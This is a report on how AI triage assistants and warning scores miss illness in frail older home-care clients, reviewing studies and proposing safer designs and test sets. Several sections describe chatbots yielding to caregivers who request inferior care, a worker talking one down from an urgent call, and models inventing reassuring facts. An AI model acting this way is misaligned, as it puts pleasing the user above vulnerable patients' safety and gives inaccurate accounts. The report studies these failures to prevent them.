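Software that checks for fever or chest pain can miss pneumonia or a heart attack in a frail client. An 88-year-old man with pneumonia may stop eating and slump in his chair, yet have a normal temperature and hardly cough. A 90-year-old woman having a heart attack may feel sick and exhausted and want to go back to bed, but have no chest pain.

When a fixed rule misses illness in a frail client, the fault lies in its thresholds. NEWS2 adds no points for a high temperature until it passes 38°C, and a frail person with an infection may never get that hot. Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, tested a score that Belgian geriatricians designed for frail older people. This score starts adding points for temperature at 37.2°C and also counts pain.

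A language model may miss the same pneumonia because most descriptions of the disease in its training text probably mention fever and cough. It can also give one reassuring detail too much weight. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on the case of a 36-year-old whose asthma had not settled after four uses of an inhaler. The tool noted a slightly raised carbon dioxide level, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". It usually advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, although the researchers had classed the case as an emergency. With the 86-year-old woman who has dementia, a model might make the same mistake because she ate half her porridge.

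### What the client says, hides or cannot say

When a worker asks a client with dementia whether anything hurts, the client may say no because she has forgotten the pain or didn't understand the question. If the worker types "no pain", the assistant will probably treat that as evidence against a fracture, which it would be for most patients. *Geriatric critical care assessment* lists dementia, depression and anxiety among the conditions that can change how older people's symptoms appear and how they communicate them.

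Some clients also conceal things from their families. Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, interviewed ten older Americans who reported early cognitive decline, each paired with a friend or relative who helped them. The older people hid from their adult children how much care they received, and many gave up everyday tasks to avoid being a burden. A daughter who tells the worker "Mum manages fine" may therefore be sincere but wrong.

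Reassurance of this kind can affect the advice. In borderline cases, where the doctors accepted either of two levels of urgency, Ramaswamy and colleagues added a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms. The share of responses that changed the level of urgency rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all the changed responses stayed within the range the doctors accepted, so the remark seldom made the advice unsafe. However, those patients could also describe their own symptoms, while a client with advanced dementia may have only her daughter's account.

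A missing baseline causes a related error. Suppose a new worker notes that a client "walks slowly with a frame, stops to rest". Last week the client walked to the shop. If the care plan records only "uses a frame", the assistant can compare the note only with older people in general. A slow walk is normal for a frail 86-year-old, so her sudden decline can be mistaken for ordinary old age.

### Reading pain from a face

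Some software is designed to detect pain without asking the client. The Department of Health and Social Care describes one such tool, which analyses images of the person's face and records muscle movements that indicate pain. The caregiver then follows prompts to record other behaviour, such as how the person moves and the sounds they make. The software combines the facial analysis and the caregiver's records into one score.

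That description does not establish how accurately the tools assess pain in people with dementia. Accuracy is hard to measure because the people who most need the tools cannot confirm the results. Researchers can compare a tool's score with a trained nurse's score on an observation scale such as PAINAD, which is designed for advanced dementia, but the two scores could agree and both be wrong. A stronger test would check whether the tool's score rises when staff move someone with a known fracture and falls after that person has had pain relief.

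Part of the pain score comes from the worker's observations, so a hurried one can lower it. A stroke or Parkinson's disease can also stiffen the face and hide an expression of pain. An agency considering such a tool should ask how often it misses pain in people with dementia, and whether the developers tested it in dim bedrooms with ordinary care workers. Until the agency has good answers, staff can use a high score as a reason to call a nurse, but should not treat a low score as evidence that the client is comfortable.

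### Delirium put down to dementia

Trained staff often miss delirium too. According to *Geriatric critical care assessment*, it goes unrecognised in as many as half of older people admitted to hospital as emergencies, especially when it makes them quiet. *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* cites an analysis in which frail hospital patients had a 66% higher risk of delirium, and *Increasing frailty is associated with higher prevalence and reduced recognition of delirium* found that staff were less likely to recognise it in frailer patients.

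These omissions can carry over into software. In the Belgian hospitals that Baeyens and colleagues studied, nurses had identified delirium in only 8.2% of patients, although the researchers expected about 23%. Such records would train a risk predictor to classify many delirious patients as not having delirium.

The effect on NEWS2 is easy to calculate. Suppose a worker finds the 86-year-old woman muttering and unable to follow a simple request, and takes a full set of readings:

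| Reading | Value | Points if the confusion is new | Points if recorded as "usual dementia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, on air | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 1 | 1 |
| Pulse per minute | 95 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature | 37.2°C | 0 | 0 |
| Confusion | – | 3 | 0 |
| Total | – | 8 | 5 |

A total of eight is high risk and calls for an emergency assessment. With "usual dementia" the total is five, which calls for an urgent assessment, although the woman is just as ill.

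Software can't determine from these readings whether the confusion is new, so the app should score it as new until someone who knows the client says otherwise. This will cause false alarms about people with long-standing dementia, which the agency can reduce by recording what each client is normally like. A specific note such as "knows her daughter but not the day of the week" is much more useful than "has dementia".

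A language model might recognise delirium if given a full case description. In *ChatGPT-4o in delirium recognition*, Cingar Alpay, Avci and colleagues (2026) removed the word "delirium" from 20 published reports of older people with the condition and asked two models for three possible diagnoses per case. In July 2025, ChatGPT-4o listed delirium in 14 cases and DeepSeek-V2 in 10. When the researchers put all the cases into a single conversation, ChatGPT-4o's total rose to 18, perhaps because the earlier cases had primed it. An assistant used for one client at a time would not have those earlier cases.

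In five of the six delirium cases that ChatGPT-4o missed, its final diagnosis would still have justified an urgent call. It named another sudden illness or a drug effect, such as sepsis affecting the brain or lithium poisoning, but the researchers accepted only the word "delirium". In the sixth case it chose Parkinson's dementia, which could have led a worker to wait.

Every patient in the study had delirium, so a model that answered "delirium" every time would have scored 20 out of 20. Doctors who had examined the patients and seen test results also wrote the reports, which therefore gave the model far more information than a care worker's note such as "Sleepy, took two goes to get out of the chair" would.

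### Medication effects and hidden second problems

A GP prescribes a client a new sleeping tablet on Monday, and on Wednesday she is unsteady and hard to rouse. If the assistant has only last month's medication list, the tablet won't be on it, and the assistant might suggest an infection or a bad night. The same could happen with a remedy she buys herself, or with tablets she has been hiding under a cushion and has started taking again.

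A language model can do well when the prompt includes the patient's drug history. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a patient who feels sick and light-headed after starting a thiazide, a type of water tablet that can dangerously lower blood sodium. The doctors accepted either an emergency visit or an appointment within 24–48 hours. Across the 12 scenarios with those two acceptable answers, 99.5% of ChatGPT Health's responses matched one of them. However, a home care worker might not have the drug history that the prompt included.

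Other software aims to predict how medication will affect a particular older person. According to CORDIS, the I-CARE4OLD researchers found that many older people who stopped antipsychotics had fewer hospital stays and better overall outcomes. Their models also identified people at higher risk of harm from drugs with anticholinergic effects, which can cause confusion. The tool is for clinicians, but a similar warning could prompt a home care worker to ask a pharmacist for a review.

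An assistant can also miss an emergency by continuing to focus on the first problem a worker reports. Suppose a worker begins, "She's got a nasty bruise on her hip from Sunday," and adds three messages later that the client has been sick twice and is very sleepy. The client may have fallen and hit her head, and if she takes a blood thinner, she could be bleeding inside her skull.

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six language models conversations between nurses and emergency patients, a few turns at a time. They measured at five points the probability each model assigned to the correct level of urgency. The models picked up relevant details from later turns, yet assigned less probability to the correct level as the conversation went on. Clinicians wrote only 50 of the 475 conversations and a language model produced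 the rest, so the size of the effect in real conversations is uncertain. A supplier could try having the system list the facts after each message, with the most dangerous symptom at the top, and start a fresh assessment from that list.

### Invented and wrongly inferred facts

If a worker types "Tablets out, tea made", a language model might rewrite it as "took her tablets with tea", because that is what usually happens next. The tablets may still be on the saucer at lunchtime, but the next worker has no reason to look for them, and a nurse trying to explain the client's high heart rate will rule out a missed dose.

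These mistakes are more serious in advice than in summaries like those the Austrian researchers tested, because the model may use a detail it invented as a reason to recommend waiting. For example, if it adds "She is drinking normally" when the worker never mentioned drinks, dehydration will seem less likely. A supplier can reduce this danger by requiring the software to quote the worker's words for every fact it relies on and to mark everything else "not recorded".

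Asking the model how sure it is would not help much. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, including all 23 cases in which they recommended too little care for an emergency.

### End-of-life plans and refusals

A 91-year-old man with advanced heart failure has agreed with his GP that he will stay at home, and a palliative care nurse has left medicines for breathlessness in his kitchen. One night he struggles for breath. An assistant without access to his care plan would tell the worker to call 999, and he could die in an ambulance. If the assistant had the plan, it could display the palliative care team's number and tell the worker to ring it immediately.

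The software might also make the opposite error and treat a client's chest infection as less urgent because her record says "do not attempt resuscitation". But that decision covers only what happens if her heart or breathing stops, and she may well want antibiotics. In the Belgian study, 55% of patients had a recorded limit on resuscitation, or on both resuscitation and intensive care. The study still counted urgent drug treatment among the events that an early warning score should predict, partly so that it would cover these patients.

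A plan can also fail to cover what has happened. A man who has chosen to die of heart failure at home may still want an ambulance for a broken hip. The assistant should therefore quote the relevant part of the plan to the worker and connect her to someone who knows the client. It should not decide for itself that the plan makes help unnecessary.

When a client refuses to see a doctor, an assistant could err by repeatedly prompting the worker to persuade her, or by closing the concern because she declined. People are allowed to refuse treatment if they understand the decision, but new confusion can leave a client unable to understand it. The worker should report the symptoms and the refusal together so that a clinician can assess both.

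### How well early-warning scores work in frailty

Baeyens and colleagues compared the original NEWS with their geriatric score in 511 frail patients (median age 85) at three Belgian hospitals between September 2022 and February 2023. They calculated both scores afterwards, so neither influenced treatment. They checked whether a score of five or more came within 12 hours of an unexpected death, a move to intensive care, a switch to palliative care, or urgent treatment.

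| Alert rule | Share of readings before a deterioration that raised an alert | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS of 5 or more | 30% | 37% |
| NEWS of 5 or more, or 3 in any single reading | 36% | 26% |
| GEWS of 5 or more | 36% | 50% |

The first column counts full sets of readings, not patients, so a patient missed in one set may have triggered an alert in another. Even so, under each of these three rules, about two-thirds of the sets taken in the hours before a deterioration raised no alert. A looser rule (GEWS of 4 or more, or 3 in any single reading) raised an alert for 52% of those sets, but only a quarter of its alerts were correct. The researchers' version of NEWS also lacked the item for new confusion. That item helps only if staff use it, and in earlier work the researchers cite, its sensitivity was 4.3%, compared with 20.0% for a short delirium test called the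 4AT.

Other studies show a similar weakness. *Impact of frailty on the performance of the National Early Warning Score* found that a NEWS2 of five or more identified 61% of the frail Covid-19 patients who died in hospital, compared with 86% of the non-frail patients who died. The numbers were small and the confidence intervals overlap, so the true gap could be much narrower. A far larger study, *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* (Covino, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026), tested five scores on 50,645 Italians. All five were only fair at separating patients who later deteriorated from those who did not, though NEWS did best.

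Frailty does not explain every missed case. *Combining the National Early Warning Score 2 with Frailty Assessment* examined 70 cardiac arrests in a hospital in Siena. Based on their last NEWS2 score before the arrest, 11% of the patients were in the stable group, and these patients were less frail than the others.

All of these patients were in hospital, where nurses took the readings. Baeyens and colleagues report that even there, staff often estimated the breathing rate instead of counting it. A home care worker with a borrowed oximeter is unlikely to take more accurate readings, so agencies should expect NEWS2 to miss at least as many deteriorating clients as it does on a ward.

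The evidence for soft signs is less direct, and randomised trials of deterioration tools are rare. Baeyens and colleagues cite research that found NEWS more useful when combined with nurses' structured intuition, and they recommend that nurses act on a strong gut feeling whatever the score. That supports asking workers for their concerns, although a ward nurse's intuition depends on training that few home care workers have had. An agency that uses RESTORE2 mini could assess the tool by checking, after each emergency admission, what the worker had answered at the previous visit.

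### Tests of language-model triage

ChatGPT Health advised waiting 24–48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%) where the correct answer was clearly the emergency department. This is the best-known figure on AI triage, and it comes from a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. The researchers wrote 60 patient descriptions and varied the patient's race and sex, reassurance from family, and obstacles to getting care, which produced 960 responses. They ran the test on 9–11 January 2026, when, according to their log, ChatGPT Health used GPT-5 mini, a small model.

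Those 64 responses came from only two scenarios, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no such errors in another 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. Across all 192 responses, the error rate was 17%, so these results do not show that AI misses half of all emergencies.

ChatGPT Health recognised the emergencies with dramatic signs and made its mistakes on those where the danger lay in how the illness was developing. This difference matters more for home care than the headline result, because a frail client's emergency is much more likely to be of the second kind, as when she eats a little less each day.

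*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original instructions, the models under-triaged the same four emergency descriptions 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a patient's own words, the rate was 21% if the models had to answer with a single letter and 50% if they could answer freely. All the free answers that counted as errors advised the patient to see someone that day, and often told them to go to the emergency department if a test result was high. The doctor who checked a sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma case had to be an emergency.

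Conditional advice of this kind made up 60% of all the free answers. It is sensible for a patient who can check her own blood sugar. But "call 999 if she is more confused than usual" leaves the hardest judgement to the worker, who on a first visit does not know how confused the client usually is.

Several other tests give under-triage rates for particular groups or products. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems, *Large language models for late-life depression* covers older people with depression, and *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* tests a single assistant on simulated cases.

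| Test | Model | Cases | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health, January 2026 | 64 responses to two kinds of emergency | 52% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six models, including GPT-5.4 | The same emergencies, without the variations | 17–50%, depending on the format |
| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* | ChatGPT-5.5; Gemini 3.5 Flash; Grok 4.1 | 50 high-risk responses each | 8%; 16%; 22% |
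| *Large language models for late-life depression* | ChatGPT; Gemini; Doubao | 90 responses each | 10%; 16%; 22% |
| *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* | Personal Health Assistant | 406 urgent cases | 7% |

The rates are not directly comparable because the cases and the definitions of urgency differ. The Personal Health Assistant also failed a limit its developers had set in advance, as the upper end of the confidence interval was 9.8% and had to be below 5%.

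*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from 2026, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2%. None of the studies it covered reported serious harm from AI triage. In one study, 11% of assessments understated the urgency, but none of those patients had life-threatening symptoms.

Models can also be too cautious. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with ten doctors. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did. The models were also sensitive to tone. GPT-4o matched the doctors' majority view in 91.7% of the original cases, but its accuracy fell by about ten percentage points when the same patient wrote in more emotional or colloquial language. Two workers who describe the same client differently could therefore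 get different advice.

These tests provide very little evidence about frail or cognitively impaired people. None of the 39 diagnoses in Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement is dementia, delirium or frailty. Their prompts are in the first person, as if the patient had typed them, and a delirious client could not have written them. The depression test covers older people but a different illness. The delirium study is closest to home care, but it has only 20 cases, and newer versions of both models have come out since.

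Human staff also make triage errors. *Comparing Older Adults Assigned a Low Acuity Triage Score*, a study of two Canadian emergency departments, suggests that staff are most likely to under-triage people aged 85 and over. An assistant that misses one urgent case in ten could still be an improvement if the workers it advises miss two in ten, but a comparison requires both to assess the same clients.

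### Better models and missing information

ChatGPT-5.5 made fewer than half as many high-risk errors as Grok 4.1 on the same breathing questions, so the choice of model matters. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added test results and vital signs to descriptions with one correct answer, ChatGPT Health's accuracy rose from 55% to 78%. Most of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary referrals, while emergency under-triage rose from 47% to 56%, though this could be chance. Giving workers more instruments may therefore do little to prevent the most dangerous errors.

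Each of the errors described above has a part that a better model could fix and a part that depends on someone in the home or the office:

| Error | What a better model could do | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting fever or chest pain | Recognise less typical patterns | A note that the client has changed |
| Believing "no pain" | Give the answer less weight | A description of how she moves and sleeps |
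| No baseline | Ask what she was like last week | Someone who saw her then |
| Delirium put down to dementia | Ask when the confusion began | The answer |
| Medication effect missed | Link the drug to the symptom | A current list, including missed doses |
| Second problem hidden | Reassess after every message | A worker who mentions it |
| Invented fact | Invent less often | The worker's original words |
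| Plan or refusal ignored | Apply the plan to the right situation | The current plan and the client's wishes |

Companies have released newer models since these tests, so the middle column will probably improve. The last column will improve only if agencies keep care plans up to date, send the same workers to the same clients, and give them time to write more detailed notes than "all fine". A good assistant can reveal missing information by asking the right question and escalating when the worker answers "don't know".

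### A test set for home care

Existing test sets barely cover these errors. *ADRD-Bench* (2026) reports that in most existing medical benchmarks, less than 1% of the questions are about dementia, and it adds 149 questions on caregiving. Test questions can show whether a model knows what delirium is, but not whether it would recognise delirium in a worker's note. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) includes eldercare among its 450 cases, but it mainly tests whether models give in to a caregiver's preferences.

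A better test set would start with real notes that home care workers wrote about frail clients, with names removed and spelling mistakes kept. Researchers would find out what happened to each client over the following week. Without knowing the outcome, a panel of geriatricians, GPs and community nurses would then decide how urgently each client needed help when the note was written. Where the panel members disagreed, the test should accept a range of answers.

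Each test case would have two versions that differ by one fact, such as whether a client's confusion began last night or has been the same for two years. Other pairs would differ in whether the client has started a new tablet, fell on Sunday or has an end-of-life plan. The assistant would pass only if it got both versions right, so software that always advised calling 999 would fail.

The assistant should also be able to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the answers in advance so that every model tested receives the same information. For home care, many answers should be "don't know" or "I haven't got a blood pressure cuff".

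The set would have to be large. If an assistant handled 60 urgent cases of one kind without a mistake, its true error rate for that kind could still be about 5%. Covering all eight errors would take at least 480 urgent cases, each paired with a less urgent version. Repeating the same case many times would test whether the answers are consistent, but it would not replace new cases, since 64 responses to two scenarios cover only two illnesses.

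Researchers should give the same notes to home care workers with no help, to workers with the RESTORE2 mini checklist, and to on-call nurses. If the assistant missed more urgent cases than workers using the paper checklist, an agency would have no good reason to let it advise on symptoms.

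## What happens to AI advice when it passes through a care worker

An assistant could pass every case in such a test and still give bad advice on a real visit, because the test supplies a finished note, whereas a worker has to choose what to type. A client with dementia may not remember when her sleepiness began, and she rarely sees what the worker has written, so she may not catch a mistake that a clinic patient might correct. The worker then reads the answer and decides whether to follow it. Even a model that uses its input well can't make up for errors at these steps.

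### People using a model did worse than the model alone

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the problem with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly gave participants one of three language models or told them to use whatever they normally would, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

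| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | Alone: chose the right response | With a participant: mentioned a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

The participants' own final answers were worse still. Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. Those without a model chose the right response about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

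The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out information the model needed. Only seven of those 16 users added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one received the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

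Participants also failed to use good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants did hardly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

A care worker has to notice the facts herself, which makes her task harder than that of the participants, who had every fact in writing. But she may know the client well and has at least some training. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Nature Asia (2026) reports the researchers' conclusion that current models are not ready for direct patient care. The results are another reason to show a home care worker one action instead of a list of possible illnesses.

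### Questions the assistant does not ask

When a first message is incomplete, a good triage nurse asks about what is missing. Language models seem to be worse at this than experienced clinicians. In the simulated psychiatric interviews of *MentalHospital* (2026), the best models scored 3.72 for professional interviewing, which includes gathering information efficiently, while human experts scored 4.25. For expressed empathy, the models scored 2.16 and the experts 1.22. A psychiatric interview differs greatly from a question about porridge, but the combination is worrying because a worker could easily take a warm reply as a sign that the assistant has understood the situation, when it has not asked whether the client is drinking.

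Shi, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design*, interviewed 16 people who cared for someone with dementia, nearly all of them relatives, while they tried a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Fifteen found it helpful. One participant wished it would ask her questions too and, after a slow reply, wondered how it would handle something urgent. Another took a pause to mean the chatbot was thinking about her hard question, which made it seem more intelligent to her.

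The researchers listed "risk of false assurance in emergencies" among the chatbot's weaknesses, along with the lack of any way to escalate a crisis. This was their own warning and did not come from a participant's experience. The scenarios covered problems such as burnout, family tension and aggressive behaviour, but no medical emergencies.

### The role in the assistant's instructions

A supplier can change how an assistant responds by giving it a different role. *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* tested this with 5,000 questions that family caregivers had posted in two online dementia communities. The researchers instructed three models to explain the evidence (Inform), assess urgency and give next steps (Coach), offer reassurance and shared experience (Relate), or reflect the caregiver's feelings without directing them (Listen). For each question, the models received the same retrieved information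 in every role.

Another model, GPT-5-nano, then checked the responses for inattention, overconfidence, inaccurate information, uncritical agreement, and bias or stigma. The table gives the average share of these checks that found a problem, for questions that sought only information:

| Model | No role | Inform | Coach | Relate | Listen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.5% | 5.4% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
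| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.5% | 11.8% | 14.4% | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 23.2% | 9.5% | 28.1% | 12.1% | 20.3% |

Of the four roles, Coach is the closest to what a home care worker would want, and it scored highest with every model. With Llama, it still did much better than the version without a role, but that version also lacked the retrieved dementia information, so the difference may not be due to the role alone.

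When 125 people rated a sample of the responses, they tended to find the more directive and informative ones more helpful or trustworthy, despite their higher risk scores. An agency that relied on a staff satisfaction survey could therefore choose a riskier assistant. The risk scores do not measure how much harm the responses would do, because the checklist counts problems without weighing their severity. All three models are small or old by current standards.

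### When the caregiver wants a particular answer

Sycophancy is more dangerous in care than in most uses of a chatbot, because the person who presses for an answer is not the one who suffers if it is wrong. The October 2026 study *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* tested this with cases about older people, children and animals. Its 150 eldercare cases draw on 11 guideline documents, including criteria for reviewing older people's medicines. Each describes a patient and gives a question from the patient's adult child, a recommended action and an inferior one. The model is told to answer as a physician.

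In one case, a 78-year-old man with chronic lung disease had oxygen saturations of 87% and 88% while stable. When his child asked an open question about treatment, Qwen 3 8B recommended an assessment for home oxygen. When the child said they would prefer to carry on without it, the model's first reply recommended doing so.

The researchers wrote the caregiver's side in 13 versions. Five styles of caregiver each appeared with and without a request for the inferior action:

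- one who stresses what is realistically manageable
- one who appeals to beliefs about responsible care
- one who seeks validation
- one who claims to know the patient best
- one who expresses fear, guilt or distress

The other three versions had no particular style. In these the caregiver asked neutrally, requested the inferior action, or requested the recommended one.

GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the caregiver's messages over as many as five exchanges, with instructions not to add any symptom or other fact about the patient. GPT-6 Luna judged the replies against the guidelines. It classed care as inappropriate if the plan put the patient at a meaningful clinical disadvantage. The main measure covers only cases in which the model first answered the neutral question appropriately. It gives the share of those cases in which an inappropriate reply appeared by the fifth exchange. These are the eldercare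 results:

| Model | Neutral conversation | Caregiver requests inferior care | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.1% | 32.9% | 30.8 (23.3 to 38.8) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.7% | 35.1% | 30.4 (22.1 to 38.7) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 4.9% | 11.1% | 6.2 (1.4 to 11.6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.9% | 46.5% | 29.6 (19.9 to 39.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.7% | 67.9% | 52.1 (41.8 to 62.0) |
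| Kimi K2.5 | 30.2% | 37.4% | 7.2 (−4.2 to 18.1) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.2% | 77.0% | 27.9 (15.7 to 40.3) |

The caregiver's style alone changed the eldercare rates by only −2.1 to +4.1 points. Requesting a particular action had a much larger effect, although Muse Spark's low rate shows that a model can comply with such requests less often.

Most of the failures came after the first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed them. In a subset of 112 eldercare cases, the average failure rate across the seven models was 5.5% at the first reply, 25.5% by the second and 44.7% by the fifth.

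Two medical trainees checked 30 pairs of conversations about older people and children, each pair with one neutral conversation and one that included a request for inferior care. Among the conversations with the request, the trainees found 14 and 13 failures, and the AI judge found 14. Among the neutral ones, each trainee found eight failures and the judge found none. The difference in failure rates was therefore 46.7 percentage points according to the judge, but 20.0 and 16.7 according to the trainees, with confidence intervals that reached or crossed zero. The sampling explains part of this gap, because the researchers had chosen neutral conversations that the judge had passed. The trainees' results support the high failure rate when inferior care is requested, but leave more doubt about how much of it the request caused.

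Models gave in to requests about equally often whether they came from the patient or the patient's adult child. When the child wanted inferior care, only 14.1% of the replies examined included a question about the patient's wishes or a recommendation to check them.

### From an adult child to a paid worker

Applying these results to home care workers is an inference. A worker would seldom argue against home oxygen, but she might well want to hear that a phone call can wait. In the closest cases, which concern referral and coordination of care, GPT-5.6 Sol kept to appropriate care 83.3% of the time when the caregiver wanted something else, and Kimi K2.5 did so 56.1% of the time, across all three kinds of patient. An assistant restricted to an agency's protocols might keep to appropriate care more often than a model playing a physician.

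The caregivers were also simulated and were instructed to keep asking, so the study cannot show how often a real worker would do so. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models as a check, the simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted those of the real users.

In another respect, the test was easier than a home visit because the model had a complete and accurate description of the patient throughout. The caregiver could influence the model's advice but not hide information from it, whereas a home care worker can unintentionally do both.

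### Time, language and blame

Time pressure may be especially likely to change the advice. When a caregiver asked for inferior care, stressing what was manageable produced the highest failure rate of the five caregiver styles with every model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate across the three kinds of patient was 65.2%, compared with 33.9% for the request alone. A caregiver who says "This is the only option I can manage" is making a similar point to a worker who says "I have another client at quarter past nine." A worker in a hurry will also type less and stop answering questions sooner.

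Language differences can distort a worker's report before it reaches the assistant. A Spanish-speaking aide who describes a client as "mareada" may mean that she is dizzy or that she feels sick. If the software translates it as "nauseous", the assistant may ask about food when it should ask about a fall. Negative questions can also cause errors, because a worker whose first language uses "yes" to confirm a negative may answer "yes" to "She isn't confused?" to mean that the client isn't confused. An agency can avoid these errors by using short, positively worded questions that a fluent speaker has translated in advance, and by keeping the worker's original words for the nurse.

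These measures still need to be tested with the workers who will use the app. Green and colleagues held design workshops with 18 home care aides and six nursing assistants. They gave one group, whose members mainly spoke Spanish, a facilitator who could translate, but a worker using an app alone does not have that help.

The workshops were about sensors in the home, but the participants' worries also apply to chatbots. They thought the records could document difficult working conditions but could also lead others to misinterpret their behaviour. A chatbot conversation also leaves a record, so a worker who types "she's been like this since yesterday" reveals that she did not report it yesterday. To avoid this, she may write "sleepy today" instead, and the nurse then loses the best clue to whether the woman has delirium.

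Fear of blame could also make a worker report too much, including trivial signs such as a yawn, to protect herself. An agency can reduce both problems by promising not to discipline anyone who reports late in good faith, and by accepting "not sure when it started" as an answer.

### How a hurried worker can talk the urgency down

Suppose the worker who visits the 86-year-old woman is running late on that Tuesday morning. She types the same note about sleepiness, porridge and the chair into an ordinary chatbot, which recommends that she call the nurse before leaving.

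She replies that the woman was probably up late watching television, and that she has another client at quarter past nine. The chatbot answers that a bad night could explain the sleepiness, but that a call today would still be sensible. She types that the nurse never picks up, so she'll put it in the notes and the lunchtime carer can keep an eye on her, if that's OK. This time the chatbot says that sounds reasonable, as long as someone calls if the woman becomes harder to wake.

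The advice has changed from calling now to leaving a note for later, although nothing about the woman is different. The television explanation was a guess, and the next client and the unanswered phone have no bearing on how ill she is. The final condition is also useless, because nobody will be there before lunchtime to notice if she becomes harder to wake.

A supplier could tell the model to put the client first, but this only partly solves the problem. When the sycophancy study added such an instruction in its cases about children, Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate on requests for inferior care fell from 64.8% to 48.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 37.3% to 34.5%, which could be chance.

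A stronger fix begins with questions that the worker must answer before she gets any advice short of an emergency instruction:

- When did you or anyone else last see her as she usually is?
- Does she wake fully and stay awake when you speak to her?
- Is she more confused than usual?
- What has she drunk today?
- Has she fallen or started a new medicine this week?

The worker can answer "don't know" to any question, and the app treats that as a reason for more caution. Ordinary code then looks up the nurse's minimum urgency level for those answers. The language model can only raise that level. The level can fall only if the worker records a new observation or corrects an old one, and never below the nurse's minimum for the updated answers.

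On the Tuesday visit, this would work as follows:

| What the worker enters | New fact about the client? | Urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepy, half her porridge, two goes to stand; "don't know" whether she stays awake | Yes | Ring the nurse before leaving |
| "Probably up late" | No, a guess | Unchanged |
| "I've got another client at 9.15" | No | Unchanged |
| Spoke to her, and she could not stay awake | Yes | Call 999 |

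The level could have fallen if she had found the woman wide awake and the notes from the past two weeks had described the same slow mornings. A remark from the daughter that her mother is "always tired" should prompt a check of those notes but not lower the level by itself.

The supplier can add more protection by having the software set the urgency from the recorded answers alone, so that the model setting it never receives the worker's plea to wait. A separate model could still reply to her kindly and explain why the call matters.

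Under this design, a worker can still tap "stays awake" without checking, so the app should log every changed answer and ask what she did to find out. A mistaken entry can also keep a false alarm going until someone corrects it. The rule also doesn't cover a nurse who never picks up. In that case, the app should send the nurse the worker's answers, request a call back, and pass the concern to a named substitute if nobody responds within a set time. Otherwise the worker will learn to give whatever answers let her leave.

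### A field study of the whole chain

Researchers could start by having home care workers visit an actor who plays a drowsy client, with a care plan on the table and another visit due in half an hour. This would show what workers notice, type and do, without putting anyone at risk. But an actor cannot fake a raised pulse, and workers who know they are being tested may be unusually careful.

Settling this would take a study of real visits. Researchers could randomly assign agency branches to use an ordinary chat assistant, an assistant with required questions and locked urgency levels, or a nurse phone line without AI. Within an hour or two of selected visits, a nurse who did not know what advice the worker had received would see the client and judge what help the client had needed. The nurse would see every client whose worker had reported a change, and a random sample of the others to account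 for illnesses that workers did not mention.

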